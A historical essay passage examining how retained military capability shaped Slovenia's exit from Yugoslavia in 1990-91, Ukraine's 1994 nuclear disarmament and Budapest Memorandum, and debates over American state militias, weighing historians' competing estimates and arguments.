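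In peacetime the republics had a share in commanding them. In war, or under an imminent threat of it, the federal Presidency would have commanded both forces. The Presidency was a collective head of state with a member from each republic and province. A force with local stores, local officers and reservists who knew the roads could also protect a republic from the federation, though nobody had designed the system for that purpose.

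After Tito died in 1980, the army began to dismantle the system. A reorganisation in the late 1980s placed the Territorial Defence under the army's regional commands. In *Armija i Slovenija 1984.–1991. godine* (2021), the Croatian historian Marijan considers this unconstitutional. According to Šteiner's *The Manoeuvre Structure of National Protection and the Beginnings of Resistance* (2026), the next stage of the army's plans was to dissolve the Territorial Defence by 1995.

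### The order of 15 May 1990

In the spring of 1990, anti-communist parties won the first multi-party elections in Slovenia and Croatia. The army's leaders feared for socialism and the federation. *Projekt MSNZ*, the closing chapter of a 2010 study from Slovenia's Institute of Contemporary History, reports that on 27 April they approved a plan to move the Territorial Defence's weapons into army depots. They had disarmed Kosovo's Territorial Defence in much the same way in 1982.

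The order reached Slovenia's thirteen regional commanders on 15 May, the day before the new government took office, and gave them until 7 p.m. on 19 May to comply. General Ivan Hočevar, who commanded Slovenia's Territorial Defence and remained loyal to the army, described it as an ordinary security measure, saying that thieves had been robbing poorly guarded stores in Bosnia.

Many of his local officers did not believe him. In Slovenske Konjice, 27 officers and their friends signed a statement on the evening of 17 May demanding that the municipality keep all its weapons. The new defence secretary, Janez Janša, banned the handover that day, and the republic's presidency under Milan Kučan backed him on 18 May, according to RTV Slovenija. By then municipalities had handed over most of the weapons. Military historian Kladnik's *Nastajanje slovenskih oboroženih sil* (2021) lists sixteen municipalities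 that kept theirs.

Svete judges the operation very successful from the army's point of view. He also grants that the army was right about the threat, since many members of the Territorial Defence, especially in the lower ranks, were going to follow the new government. The authority's usual worry about retained capability was well founded here. But the attempt to remove that capability persuaded Slovenia's new leaders that the army was their enemy, and Šteiner says it set off the resistance that followed.

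### How much did Slovenia keep?

Historians disagree widely about how many weapons stayed in Slovenian hands. *Clandestine Blue Network*, the English summary of the institute's study, gives about 16 percent, or some 15,000 infantry weapons. Marijan cites the army's own estimate of 14.5 percent, or 12,753 weapons and 126 tonnes of ammunition. Čelik (2008) writes that the army took almost everything. But *Projekt MSNZ*, in the same volume as the 16 percent figure, says about 60,000 weapons remained outside the army's control, not counting police weapons.

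The two lower figures agree well. If 15,000 weapons were 16 percent of the stock, the total was about 94,000, and the army's numbers imply about 88,000. With either total, 60,000 would be roughly two-thirds of the stock, which is inconsistent with the army having taken 85 percent of it. Perhaps the larger figure includes obsolete weapons, or arms that factories and defence offices held outside the Territorial Defence's own inventory. Neither text explains the difference.

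Planning over the following months supports the lower figures. Slovenia's secret defence organisation counted on about 21,000 reservists, and *Projekt MSNZ* itself says the supply of weapons set this limit, since at least 50,000 more men were available. With 60,000 usable weapons, the planners would have had little reason to stop at 21,000.

### A secret command

The first resistance groups formed within weeks of the order. Some recruited hunters with their own guns, and several set up hidden arms stores. Igor Bavčar, the interior secretary, expected a war of five to ten years. To bring the groups under one command, he and Janša used National Protection, an almost forgotten kind of home guard that watched over factories and neighbourhoods with antiquated weapons. Federal law left National Protection to the republics. On 29 August 1990 Bavčar appointed a reserve captain, Tone Krkovič, to lead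 it, and the new organisation became known as the Manoeuvre Structure of National Protection, or MSNZ.

By late September it had one headquarters for the republic, 13 for the regions and 62 for the municipalities. Besides the 21,000 reservists, its plans included about 10,000 regular and reserve police, whose weapons the army had not taken. Recruitment depended on personal trust. Štefan Šemrov, who became a regional chief, had 48 hours to decide whether to take part.

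Most of this army existed only on paper. Svete found that the organisers had told the commanders of the chosen units roughly what was planned but had not told the soldiers. If the federal army attacked, the MSNZ was to use the weapons Slovenia had kept to secure key sites and raid army depots to get the others back, so that the whole Territorial Defence could mobilise.

Writers still disagree about whether this was legal. Čelik and Kladnik regard National Protection as lawful cover, while *Clandestine Blue Network* describes an organisation that the legislation did not authorise. The early groups, at least, seem to have had no legal basis. A policeman who helped organise one told researchers that it had been completely illegal. Svete concludes that Kučan had no formal knowledge of the MSNZ until a meeting on 14 September. In July, some of the police organisers worried that if there were too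 many paramilitary groups, they would mainly threaten one another. A republic that secretly arms itself against the centre can create armed groups that its own elected leaders do not control.

The secrecy did not last long. On 27 and 28 September the Slovenian assembly passed constitutional amendments that gave the republic peacetime command of the Territorial Defence, and the presidency appointed a new commander, Janez Slapar. Hočevar posted guards at his headquarters, but MSNZ officers already controlled the units. On 4 October Krkovič handed his organisation over to Slapar.

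The federal Presidency responded with orders it could not enforce. On 2 October it transferred command of Slovenia's force to the army's regional headquarters in Zagreb, but Marijan thinks the army could not have carried out this order without a clash. In early December the army prepared to seize Slovenia's conscription offices, then called off the operation at the last moment. Marijan cannot say why. On 12 December the Presidency gave all unauthorised formations ten days to disband. Five days later, Slovenia held the first public parade of its new force. On 18 December the federal government threatened to use force to preserve the union, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Yugoslavia/Slovenia (1990-1992)*. On 23 December, 88.5 percent of all eligible voters in Slovenia voted for independence.

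Slovenia also bought weapons abroad, although four members of its presidency signed a declaration in February 1991 calling for a country without an army, and the opposition delayed the defence budget. Kladnik reports that the first shipment, in December 1990, contained only 400 rifles, 40 pistols and 10 anti-tank weapons. A much larger one arrived on 21 June 1991, four days before independence, with 5,000 automatic rifles, five million rounds of ammunition, more than 1,000 anti-tank weapons and several dozen anti-aircraft missiles.

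By Kladnik's account, the Territorial Defence had arms and ammunition for 35,000 people on the eve of the war. If it had kept 15,000 weapons and bought about 5,400 rifles, nearly 15,000 weapons remain unaccounted for. Some were probably weapons taken back from army barracks before the war, and Kladnik does not list the contents of at least one other shipment. The lower estimates of what Slovenia kept may also be somewhat too low. On those estimates, however, the weapons Slovenia kept in May 1990 made up less than half of what it had thirteen months later.

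### The Ten-Day War

Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June 1991. That night the federal government decided to take back Slovenia's border posts, which were also a major source of customs revenue. Only the federal Presidency could properly order the army into action, and it had not functioned since mid-May because Serbia was obstructing it. The government therefore presented the operation as help for the federal police and customs service.

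The Yugoslav army had between 20,000 and 25,000 soldiers and about 250 tanks in Slovenia, with another 100 tanks arriving from Croatia. But when the operation began on 27 June, it committed only 1,990 soldiers, according to Marijan, along with 361 federal police and 270 customs officers. The commanders had planned a show of force and expected little resistance. Slovenia had 15,000 members of the Territorial Defence in action on the first day and about 35,000 in all, plus at least 7,000 police.

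The federal columns moved along narrow roads that the Slovenians had blocked with lorries and other obstacles. At about nine in the morning Slovenia cut off electricity, water and food to the army's barracks. By midnight the army had reached most of the crossings into Italy and Austria, but its soldiers there were isolated and other units were stranded between barricades. In the following days Slovenian forces attacked these troops with anti-tank weapons, took many prisoner and captured several depots. Many of the army's conscripts, who came from all over Yugoslavia, deserted or surrendered.

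The heaviest fighting came on 2 July. The army agreed to a ceasefire the next day, and by 4 July Slovenia held all its border crossings, according to The Slovenia Times' *Slovenia's Ten-Day War*. On 7 July, European ministers brokered an agreement on the Brioni islands under which Slovenia suspended further steps towards independence for three months. The army lost about 45 dead and 146 wounded, and nearly 4,700 of its people were taken prisoner. Slovenia lost 19 dead and 182 wounded. Air raids also killed several lorry drivers and two Austrian journalists.

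On 18 July the federal Presidency voted to withdraw the army from Slovenia, and the last soldier left on 25 October. By then war in Croatia had closed the roads south, so the army left behind about 70 percent of its weapons and equipment, including more than 200 tanks and other armoured vehicles.

### Croatia and Bosnia

The federal army took more than 200,000 weapons from Croatia's Territorial Defence in 1990. The new Croatian government had to build a force around its police, with rifles it smuggled in from abroad. By the summer of 1991 it was fighting Serb rebels backed by the federal army's tanks and artillery.

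In mid-September Croatian forces surrounded the army's barracks and cut off their water and electricity. The large garrison at Varaždin surrendered on 22 September with dozens of tanks and much of its artillery, and other garrisons followed. The weapons belonged to the central authority but were kept where a member could seize them, as the atomic plants would have been under the American plan of 1946. The captured weapons helped Croatia survive, but they came late. The town of Vukovar fell in November after a three-month siege, and by the end of the year Serb forces held at least a quarter of the republic.

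Because the Territorial Defence was organised by municipality, Serb leaders around Knin could also set up one of their own, with weapons from the federal army and Serbia. The disarmament of 1990 had therefore left the Croatian government weak without disarming the rebels. Croatia might not have been safe even if it had kept its 200,000 weapons, since some of them were in towns with Serb majorities, where local commanders might well have turned them against the government in Zagreb.

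In Bosnia the army disarmed most of the Territorial Defence as well, although Kladnik notes that some largely Croat municipalities in Herzegovina refused to give up their weapons. When the federal army formally withdrew in May 1992, it left most of its heavy weapons and many of its soldiers to the new Bosnian Serb army. A United Nations arms embargo, in force since September 1991, made it hard for the Bosnian government to get comparable weapons. The war killed about 100,000 people and left Bosnia with separate armies, which are discussed later.

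### What else set Slovenia apart?

Serbs were only about 2 percent of Slovenia's population, compared with 12 percent in Croatia and almost a third in Bosnia. Slovenia had no region where a Serb rebellion could start, and Serbian nationalists had no territorial claim there.

Marijan shows how little Serbia's leaders cared about keeping Slovenia. Early in 1990, Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, and Borisav Jović, who chaired the federal Presidency from May of that year, were already arguing for expelling it from Yugoslavia. In January 1991 Serbian and Slovenian delegations met in Belgrade. Serbia publicly respected Slovenia's wish to go its own way, and Slovenia acknowledged Serbs' interest in living in one state. During the war Milošević pressed the defence minister, Veljko Kadijević, to concentrate the army in the parts of Croatia that Serbs claimed. In terms of the coercion model,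 the people who increasingly controlled the army placed a low value on keeping Slovenia.

Slovenia also bordered Italy and Austria, so foreign journalists could easily report the fighting. European ministers were negotiating a ceasefire by the second night of the war. Marijan thinks Slovenia's victory in the media was as important to its success as its unexpected resistance.

Janša's list of reasons for the victory, which Kladnik reproduces, begins with a clear political goal and the referendum result, and also includes good intelligence, motivated soldiers and an opponent who underestimated them. Janša was defence minister at the time, so he had an interest in praising the preparations, and Kladnik relies heavily on his memoirs. Svete warns more generally that the MSNZ became a matter of prestige after 1991, and that participants competed for credit and reconstructed events to suit themselves.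 Šteiner, a former chief of Slovenia's general staff, finds in 2026 that interpretations are still divided.

### How much can retained arms explain?

Macedonia's exit casts doubt on whether a republic needed arms to leave where Belgrade had little interest in staying. Macedonia voted for independence in September 1991 with hardly any weapons of its own, and it left without a war. It negotiated the departure of the federal army, which withdrew by March 1992 with its heavy equipment. Like Slovenia, Macedonia had few Serbs, but it left several months after Slovenia, when the army was busy in Croatia and the federation was already collapsing.

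In June 1991 the federal government still wanted Slovenia's borders and customs revenue, and sent troops to take them. Without a force of its own, Slovenia would probably have lost its border posts within a day and then had to bargain under occupation. On 4 July the federal Presidency called for a return to the situation before independence, and on 12 July it ordered all forces except the army and the peacetime police to demobilise within six days. Slovenia could ignore both decisions because it controlled the territory. Its forces also made the operation much harder than the army had expected, which presumably strengthened those in Belgrade who already wanted to let Slovenia leave.

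Retained capability therefore explains much of how Slovenia won the ten-day war, but considerably less of why the Yugoslav army never came back. The army had used fewer than 2,000 soldiers in the opening operation. If Serbia's leaders had wanted Slovenia as much as they wanted parts of Croatia, Slovenia's lightly armed force of 35,000 could perhaps have fought the long guerrilla war that Bavčar expected, but it probably could not have held the country's towns and roads. No one can reliably estimate how much each cause contributed, because there were only a handful of republics and their weapons varied together with Serbia's interest in them.

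The part that came from retained capability also depended less on the weapons of May 1990 than on people. Slovenia had kept its police, municipal officers and tens of thousands of trained reservists, whom the army could not lock away as it could weapons. They gave the republic an organisation that could use imported and captured weapons almost at once. Most of what Slovenia added was exit-enabling defence, such as anti-tank weapons, which could stop a column on a mountain road but posed little danger to Vienna or Belgrade.

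Slovenia's departure still harmed those who stayed, because it removed one of Milošević's strongest opponents from federal politics and freed troops for use elsewhere. Under the decision of 18 July, the soldiers and movable equipment of the army's Ljubljana corps were to go to Bosnia.

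## What did Ukraine give up in 1994?

Ukraine left the Soviet Union in 1991, the same year Slovenia left Yugoslavia, and inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. By June 1996 it had sent the last of the warheads to Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Many people now cite Ukraine as proof that a state should never trade nuclear weapons for promises, but that argument depends on whether Ukraine could have used the ones it inherited.

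### The inherited arsenal

Ukrainian silos held 176 intercontinental missiles in 1991, according to *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017), a study based on Ukrainian and American archives. The 130 SS-19s had six warheads each and the 46 SS-24s had ten, for a total of 1,240. Ukraine also had 44 long-range bombers. Blair (1993), in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash*, estimated that the bombers had about 670 warheads, which brings the strategic total to roughly 1,900. Another 2,883 weapons were tactical, meant for use on or near a battlefield.

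Moscow kept the authority to launch the missiles. In December 1991 the former Soviet republics placed the strategic weapons under a joint command, in which the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov could order a launch. They were supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan first, over a special telephone line. Yeltsin reportedly issued a secret decree that let him skip the consultation in an emergency. According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, the launch codes stayed in the rocket army's underground command centres, but nobody denied that Moscow held the authority to use them.

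Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, mainly wanted to be able to stop a launch. He argued that if Moscow fired missiles from Ukraine, Ukrainians would suffer the retaliation for a decision they had not made. He asked for a "blocking button" that would have let Ukraine disable part of Russia's arsenal. In April 1992 the head of a firm that designed missile guidance systems told him that nobody could install one without Russia's consent. Kravchuk settled for exchanging codes with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine. This could not physically prevent a launch, and it depended on Mikhtyuk consulting Kravchuk after receiving an order from Moscow.

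It is less clear who had physical custody of the warheads. *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) discusses Mariana Budjeryn's history of Ukraine's disarmament, *Inheriting the Bomb*, which suggests that a directorate of the Russian defence ministry controlled the warhead stores. Steven Pifer, one of the American negotiators, says Ukrainian officials told his side in 1993 that only Ukrainian personnel ran the stores, and that retired Russian officers later confirmed this to him. He and Budjeryn also disagree about whether the missile commanders swore loyalty to Ukraine in 1992 or as late as February 1994, after the main bargain.

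The bomber weapons were probably the easiest to seize. Ukraine's air force seems to have held them, and Blair later called their coded locks "just gimmicks designed to buy time". But in 1993 he reported that Russia was believed to have removed guidance components from the cruise missiles.

### What would independent control have taken?

Blair thought Ukraine might get around the locks on the missiles and aim them at new targets within several months, assuming Russia did nothing to stop it. Other estimates from the period ranged from 6 to 18 months.

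The missiles themselves were badly suited to deterring Russia. A Ukrainian factory, Pivdenmash, had built the SS-24s and could maintain them, but their minimum range was 2,700 kilometres, too long to hit targets in European Russia. The SS-19s could have hit Moscow, but they ran on toxic, corrosive fuel and would reach the end of their service life in 1998.

Ukraine would have found it harder to keep a deterrent than to seize one. It had uranium mines, power reactors and two leading physics institutes, but it could not enrich uranium, reprocess used fuel or make warheads. In 1993 its space agency estimated that building enrichment and warhead plants and a new control system for the SS-24 missiles would cost about $3 billion. The foreign ministry expected the existing warheads to expire within five to ten years, after which reprocessing their material would cost $400–500 million a year.

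*Denuclearization Again?* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018) reports that Ukrainian scientists expected to need five to seven years to start enriching uranium. A programme begun in 1993 would therefore have produced its first material between 1998 and 2000, while the old warheads would have expired between 1998 and 2003. Ukraine could also have recovered material from the old warheads, so it would have needed a plant to make new warheads more urgently than it needed enrichment.

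None of this was impossible, since India, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs from a weaker starting position. Ukraine would have depended on Russia to service its warheads, but Russia depended on the Ukrainian manufacturer Pivdenmash to service some of its largest missiles. In 1991 Ukraine therefore had an unusually advanced form of nuclear latency. It lacked a working deterrent and could build one only if Russia and the United States gave it enough time.

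### From renunciation to a bargain

Ukraine first promised to give up nuclear weapons in July 1990, while it was still a Soviet republic. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Volodymyr Vassylenko, the diplomat who wrote the promise, also saw that Moscow would never let a republic leave if its missiles were tied to Moscow's control system. "By being a nuclear power we could not have full independence," he said later. In this case, giving up the most dangerous capability made it easier to leave the Soviet Union.

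Attitudes changed once Ukraine was independent and Russian politicians began to question its ownership of Crimea. In February 1992 Kravchuk halted the removal of tactical weapons to Russia. Russian officials warned that weapons left in Ukraine might be destroyed there. In April the two presidents agreed that Ukrainians could watch the warheads being dismantled, and the last tactical weapons left in May. Ukraine's parliament had meanwhile begun to demand security guarantees as a condition of giving up the rest.

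The Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992 made Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan parties to START, the American–Soviet treaty on reducing strategic arms. In return, they promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". Ukraine still claimed to own the nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia replied that the NPT had no category for a temporary nuclear power. Budjeryn (2026), in *Structure amid change*, examines why the Soviet Union's collapse changed the international order so little, with Russia taking over its place in the NPT and the Security Council.

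In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament ratified START but rejected the commitment to join the NPT. It offered to give up 42 percent of the warheads and 36 percent of the missiles, and the rest only in return for guarantees and money. The United States and Russia refused to accept this as a valid ratification.

The presidents of the three countries settled the terms in the Trilateral Statement of 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia, and Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian power stations in exchange for the warheads' uranium. The United States would help pay for destroying the missiles, silos and bombers. The statement also set out the security assurances that Ukraine would receive once it joined the NPT.

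### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

The United States, Britain and Russia gave those assurances in Budapest on 5 December 1994. In the text on the website Maailmavaade, they promised "to respect the independence and sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine". They also promised not to use force or economic coercion against it, and to consult if anyone questioned whether they were keeping these commitments. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine's entry *Budapest Memorandum* also lists a promise to call on the United Nations if Ukraine became a victim of aggression, but in the memorandum itself that promise covered only aggression in which nuclear weapons were used.

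None of the three promised to defend Ukraine or to punish a breach, and Russia could veto any Security Council action. Most of the promises repeated what the signatories had already accepted in the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 (Euromaidan Press, 2014). Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, calls the memorandum a political document with no enforcement mechanism. When American and Ukrainian officials met in March 2014 to discuss Russia's actions in Crimea, Russia refused to attend. Ukraine registered the *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the Treaty* (1994) with the United Nations that October, but registration did not create a duty to defend Ukraine.

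Translation made the promises look stronger than they were. The American negotiators chose the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a military commitment like NATO's. The Ukrainian and Russian texts, which are equally valid, use words that normally mean "guarantees". Polskie Radio (2025) still called the promises "security guarantees" in its report on the 31st anniversary.

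### The debate of 1993

In the summer of 1993, while the outcome was still open, *Foreign Affairs* published two opposing essays. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, Mearsheimer (1993) argued that Russia and Ukraine were likely to quarrel because they had a long unprotected border, a terrible history and several disputes, including one over Crimea. He judged Russia to be about three times as powerful as Ukraine and thought Ukraine's army would resist stubbornly but eventually lose. He expected no Western country to give Ukraine a serious guarantee, so he concluded that only nuclear weapons could keep Russia out.

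Mearsheimer accepted that more nuclear-armed states would mean more chances of accident, theft or irrational use, and he wanted Europe's small states to stay non-nuclear. He also acknowledged the damage to the NPT, but he considered preventing a war between Russia and Ukraine more important.

He also expected Russia to consider attacking before Ukraine's force was ready. To show why Russia would hold back, he imagined a surprise attack that destroyed every bomber and 90 percent of the missiles. Eighteen missiles would survive, carrying 128 warheads, and even 13 warheads reaching Russian cities would devastate the country. But this assumes that Ukraine could fire the surviving missiles. In the months before Ukraine gained control of them, Russia would have had to fear only that Ukraine had already done so in secret.

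Steven Miller of Harvard replied in the same issue of Foreign Affairs with *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. He thought a Ukrainian arsenal was more likely to provoke a conflict with Russia than to prevent one, though he granted that the opposing arguments about regional peace and Ukrainian security were serious and seemed convincing at first glance. Much of the disagreement was about the transition to a secure deterrent. Mearsheimer's strongest claims are about a Ukraine that already had one, while the danger of a Russian attack would have been greatest before then.

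Ukrainian politicians seemed to prefer Mearsheimer's essay. After an organisation gave members of parliament translations of both essays, they asked for 70 more copies of his and none of Miller's. Mearsheimer had called a Ukrainian deterrent inevitable, but Sinovets and Budjeryn find that hardly anyone in the leadership wanted one. The chief of the general staff recalled that nobody had asked his staff to plan for taking control of the missiles.

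Kravchuk recoiled when he thought about what it would mean to fire such weapons. His diplomats wanted compensation and recognition. Yuriy Kostenko, who led the group in parliament that wanted to keep the SS-24s for some years, thought the missiles would get Ukraine the West's attention. General Volodymyr Tolubko, the main advocate of a lasting deterrent, wanted to operate it jointly with Russia and seemed more worried about the United States than about Russia.

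But the archives are incomplete, and some of this evidence comes from interviews politicians gave more than twenty years later. Polina Sinovets herself writes in the 2025 discussion that Kravchuk was apparently interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent in 1992. He sought American money for a plant in Ukraine that would dismantle warheads but could also have helped to rebuild them.

On the whole, the archives support Miller's conclusion more than they support some of the usual arguments for it. Ukraine's diplomats feared isolation, but Sinovets and Budjeryn show that the country was technically more capable than most opponents of a deterrent assumed. Mearsheimer misjudged what Ukraine would do, but he was right about the danger of war and the weakness of Western guarantees.

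### Would a deterrent have prevented the invasion?

The assurances did not protect Ukraine in 2014 or 2022. Those failures do not show what would have happened if Ukraine had tried to keep the weapons, because the attempt would have changed the following twenty years.

If the attempt had succeeded, Ukraine might have had a few dozen reliable missiles in 2022 that could reach Moscow. President Putin's army was trying to take Kyiv and remove the government, and a government about to lose everything might well use its last weapons. Even a small chance of that would probably have deterred Putin from a war he did not have to fight. Leonid Kuchma, who signed the memorandum as Ukraine's president, has said that without nuclear weapons the country cannot respond adequately to Russia.

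The West's conduct in the war also shows how much nuclear weapons can restrain a stronger opponent. From the start, the United States ruled out sending troops. In 2023 President Biden said there was a "very strong likelihood" that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine fully ejected the Russian army. Budjeryn argues that without Russia's nuclear weapons the war would have gone very differently or might never have begun.

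A deterrent would have been less useful in 2014. Soldiers without insignia took over Crimea in a few weeks with hardly any shooting, and Ukraine could not credibly have threatened to destroy Moscow over that. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months, although Russia has thousands of warheads. Nuclear weapons seem to deter conquest much better than they deter limited attacks.

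To keep the missiles, Ukraine would first have had to take control of them in the 1990s. In *Should Ukraine Have Kept Nuclear Weapons?*, Gottemoeller recalls that she and the other American negotiators argued this would mean cutting the command lines to Moscow and connecting the missiles to a new system in Kyiv. She thinks this would have led to an early conflict with Russia, perhaps a nuclear one. In theory, such a large and visible shift in power invites a preventive attack. Russia knew where every silo was and had already threatened to destroy the tactical weapons in place.

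An attack was still far from certain, because Ukraine had large conventional forces and fallout would have drifted into Russia. Isolation was more likely. Ukraine's economy was collapsing, and the United States made its help conditional on disarmament. Russia supplied the fuel for reactors that produced about 30 percent of Ukraine's energy. Pifer adds that Ukraine would have lost Western aid and low-interest loans, and its early partnership with NATO.

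Hindsight is a poor guide to the decision, as some invented numbers show. Let *p* be the chance of a later invasion without a deterrent. Suppose that a deterrent would prevent 80 percent of such invasions, but that trying to get one would have a 15 percent chance of starting a war immediately. If the two wars would be equally bad, the attempt reduces the total risk only if 0.8*p* > 0.15, or *p* is above about 19 percent. Isolation would raise this threshold. Pifer writes that Budjeryn found no widespread fear in Kyiv in the early 1990s of a major Russian war, and that such fear could well have changed the outcome. Leaders who put the risk at 5 or 10 percent had good reason to disarm, even though Russia later invaded.

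Budjeryn still thinks that disarmament was right for Ukraine as well as for the world, according to a review of her book in Current (2023). That seems the better judgement on the evidence available in 1994. But the case for giving up the weapons is stronger than the case for the terms Ukraine accepted, and it might have obtained better ones. Blair had proposed keeping the warheads in Ukrainian depots for up to seven years, with American, Russian and Ukrainian inspectors watching them. He expected an American presence at a critical military site to give Ukraine considerable security while it negotiated. Under his plan, Ukraine would have kept custody of the weapons but been unable to use them quickly, and the question of what came next would have been postponed.

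### The forces that did the defending

Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons but kept its army. About 750,000 Soviet troops were on its territory in 1991, and it built its own armed forces out of them. It then neglected those forces for two decades. When Russia seized Crimea, Ukraine's acting defence minister said only about 6,000 infantry were ready for combat.

The war that began in the Donbas that spring forced Ukraine to rebuild its army. By February 2022 it had roughly 200,000 active soldiers and several hundred thousand veterans, and volunteers were queuing to join new territorial defence units. They stopped the Russian columns outside Kyiv with artillery and with portable anti-tank missiles, many from Britain and the United States. By early April Russia had withdrawn from the north of the country.

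Mearsheimer was right that a conventional army would not deter Russia, but he underestimated what it could do. The Russian government expected a quick victory and badly misjudged both Ukraine's ability to resist and the losses Russia would suffer. Conventional forces kept Ukraine independent, but an enormous number of people died in a war that a working deterrent might have prevented. However, Ukraine could have maintained a strong army throughout the 1990s and 2000s without breaking any promise or alarming Washington, and such an army might have made even the seizure of Crimea in 2014 look risky.

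Gottemoeller credits Ukraine's will to fight to three decades of independence, and believes that the isolation that came with keeping nuclear weapons would have stunted the country from the start. She helped negotiate the deal, so she has a reason to defend it. Ukraine also relied on weapons, money and intelligence from abroad, which a member resisting a global authority could not expect.

### The case in later negotiations

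In December 2024, on the memorandum's thirtieth anniversary, Ukraine's foreign ministry said that after this bitter experience it would accept no substitute for full NATO membership. Two months later, President Zelensky asked in an interview whether Ukraine's partners would give it nuclear weapons if they kept it out of the alliance, though he was pressing for protection more than announcing a programme. Public support for restoring Ukraine's nuclear status had already reached 49.3 percent in late 2014, above its previous high of 33 percent in 1994.

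The guarantee talks of 2025 and 2026 dealt with several of the memorandum's weaknesses. Ukraine wanted the US Congress to ratify any American guarantee so that it would bind later presidents. At the end of 2025 Zelensky said that Washington had offered a fifteen-year guarantee and that he had asked for several decades. In January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration of intent with Ukraine to station troops there after a ceasefire. Foreign soldiers would make an attack riskier for Russia even before their governments decided how to respond.

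The negotiators also argued about how much military capability Ukraine could keep. An American draft of November 2025 would have limited Ukraine's armed forces to 600,000 people and confirmed its non-nuclear status. European governments proposed a peacetime limit of 800,000. In the talks of spring 2022, Russia had wanted a limit of 85,000 and a rule that the guarantors could not act jointly without its consent. Those terms would have left Ukraine with a small army and a guarantee that Russia, the most likely attacker, could block.

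Other governments also draw lessons from Ukraine's case, though its influence is hard to separate from that of other cases. North Korea already had a favourite example, Libya, before 2014. When NATO bombed Libya in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the deal to end Libya's nuclear programme had been a way of disarming the country before attacking it. Gottemoeller expects the outcome of the war in Ukraine to matter most. If Ukraine does badly, other countries with large and dangerous neighbours may decide that they need nuclear weapons, but if it does well with allied support, they have more reason to rely on conventional defence. Budjeryn and Sinovets concluded in 2018 that future disarmament deals would cost much more and require stronger security commitments.

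## Could state militias check the American federal government?

Americans debating the new Constitution in 1787 and 1788 discussed retained capability before they had a strong central government. Each state had a militia, a part-time force that in principle included most of its free white men. The Constitution would let Congress raise a permanent army, and people asked what would happen if that army turned on the states.

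### The founding debate

James Madison calculated that state militias would far outnumber a federal army in Federalist 46, one of the newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote to defend the Constitution. In the passage reprinted in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 12*, he assumed that no country could support a standing army larger than a hundredth of its population. For the United States, that meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 men. Nearly half a million militiamen would oppose them, outnumbering them by between 17 and 20 to one.

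Those odds require the states to act together. Half a million men divided among thirteen states is about 38,000 each, so an average state would have had only slightly more men than the largest army Madison imagined. He was thinking of a usurpation that alarmed every state at once. Hamilton argued similarly in Federalist 28 that state legislatures could organise the opposition, and that if the army defeated one state, distant ones could send fresh forces. Neither essay gives much reason to think that a state could resist the federal government alone.

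Hamilton also thought the militia would make a large army less likely. He wrote in Federalist 29 that if the federal government could call on militiamen to enforce the law, it would have less need for soldiers, which would prevent an army more surely than "a thousand prohibitions upon paper". He had warned in Federalist 28 that the government would sometimes need a different kind of force against rebellions. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution reproduces both essays.

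These essays are hard to reconcile with another of Hamilton's arguments. As the University of Louisville's *On Standing Armies and Militias* points out, *The Federalist* also says that only a professional army can defeat a professional army, and that militias alone would not have won American independence. Militiamen who outnumbered the army 17 to one and were defending their own towns might still have made an occupation hopeless, but Madison's numbers probably overstated their strength.

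Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, doubted that the militia would stay fit to check the federal government. At Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788, George Mason warned that Congress could destroy the militia by neglecting to arm and train it. Patrick Henry said the state might end up without a single musket. Luther Martin told Maryland's legislature that Congress could let the militia decay when it wanted an excuse for a standing army, or march Maryland's men to the far end of the union. Madison replied that the states would keep a power of their own to arm their militias. Virginia asked for an amendment saying so, but the Senate rejected it in 1789.

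### What the Constitution gave to each side

Congress may raise armies, but it cannot fund them for more than two years at a time, so each newly elected House has to decide again whether to pay for them. Congress may also call out the militia to enforce federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions. It makes the rules for organising, arming and disciplining the militia, and the president commands any part of it in federal service.

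The states appoint the militia's officers and train the men according to Congress's rules. A state needs Congress's consent to keep troops or warships in peacetime, or to go to war unless an enemy has invaded or is about to. A state could therefore have many armed and partly trained citizens but no professional army. The power to appoint officers mattered because in a crisis the men would take orders from somebody the state had chosen, as Slovenia's reservists did in 1990.

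The Second Amendment, ratified in 1791, calls a well-regulated militia necessary to the security of a free state and protects the people's right to keep and bear arms. The amendment made it harder for Congress to disarm the men the militia depended on, but left Congress's powers over the militia unchanged. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the right also belongs to individuals with no connection to a militia.

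None of these clauses mentions leaving the union. Madison and Hamilton defended state forces as protection against tyranny within the union, and Madison later denied that a single state could cancel a federal law or secede at will. The Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that no state had a right to leave on its own. The states had soldiers but no right of exit, like the princes in Saint-Pierre's plan.

### Neither one state nor many

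In *The Philadelphian system* (2009), an article first printed in 1995, Daniel Deudney argues that the American union between 1787 and 1861 was something between a state and a system of separate states. It lacked the monopoly of legitimate violence that would have made it a real state, but its members had too little autonomy for it to be an ordinary system of states. He calls this form "negarchy" and presents it as an answer to both war between states and despotism at home. *The Long View*, a review of Deudney's later book *Bounding Power*, describes the early union in his account as an "anti-state" with a built-in balance of power.

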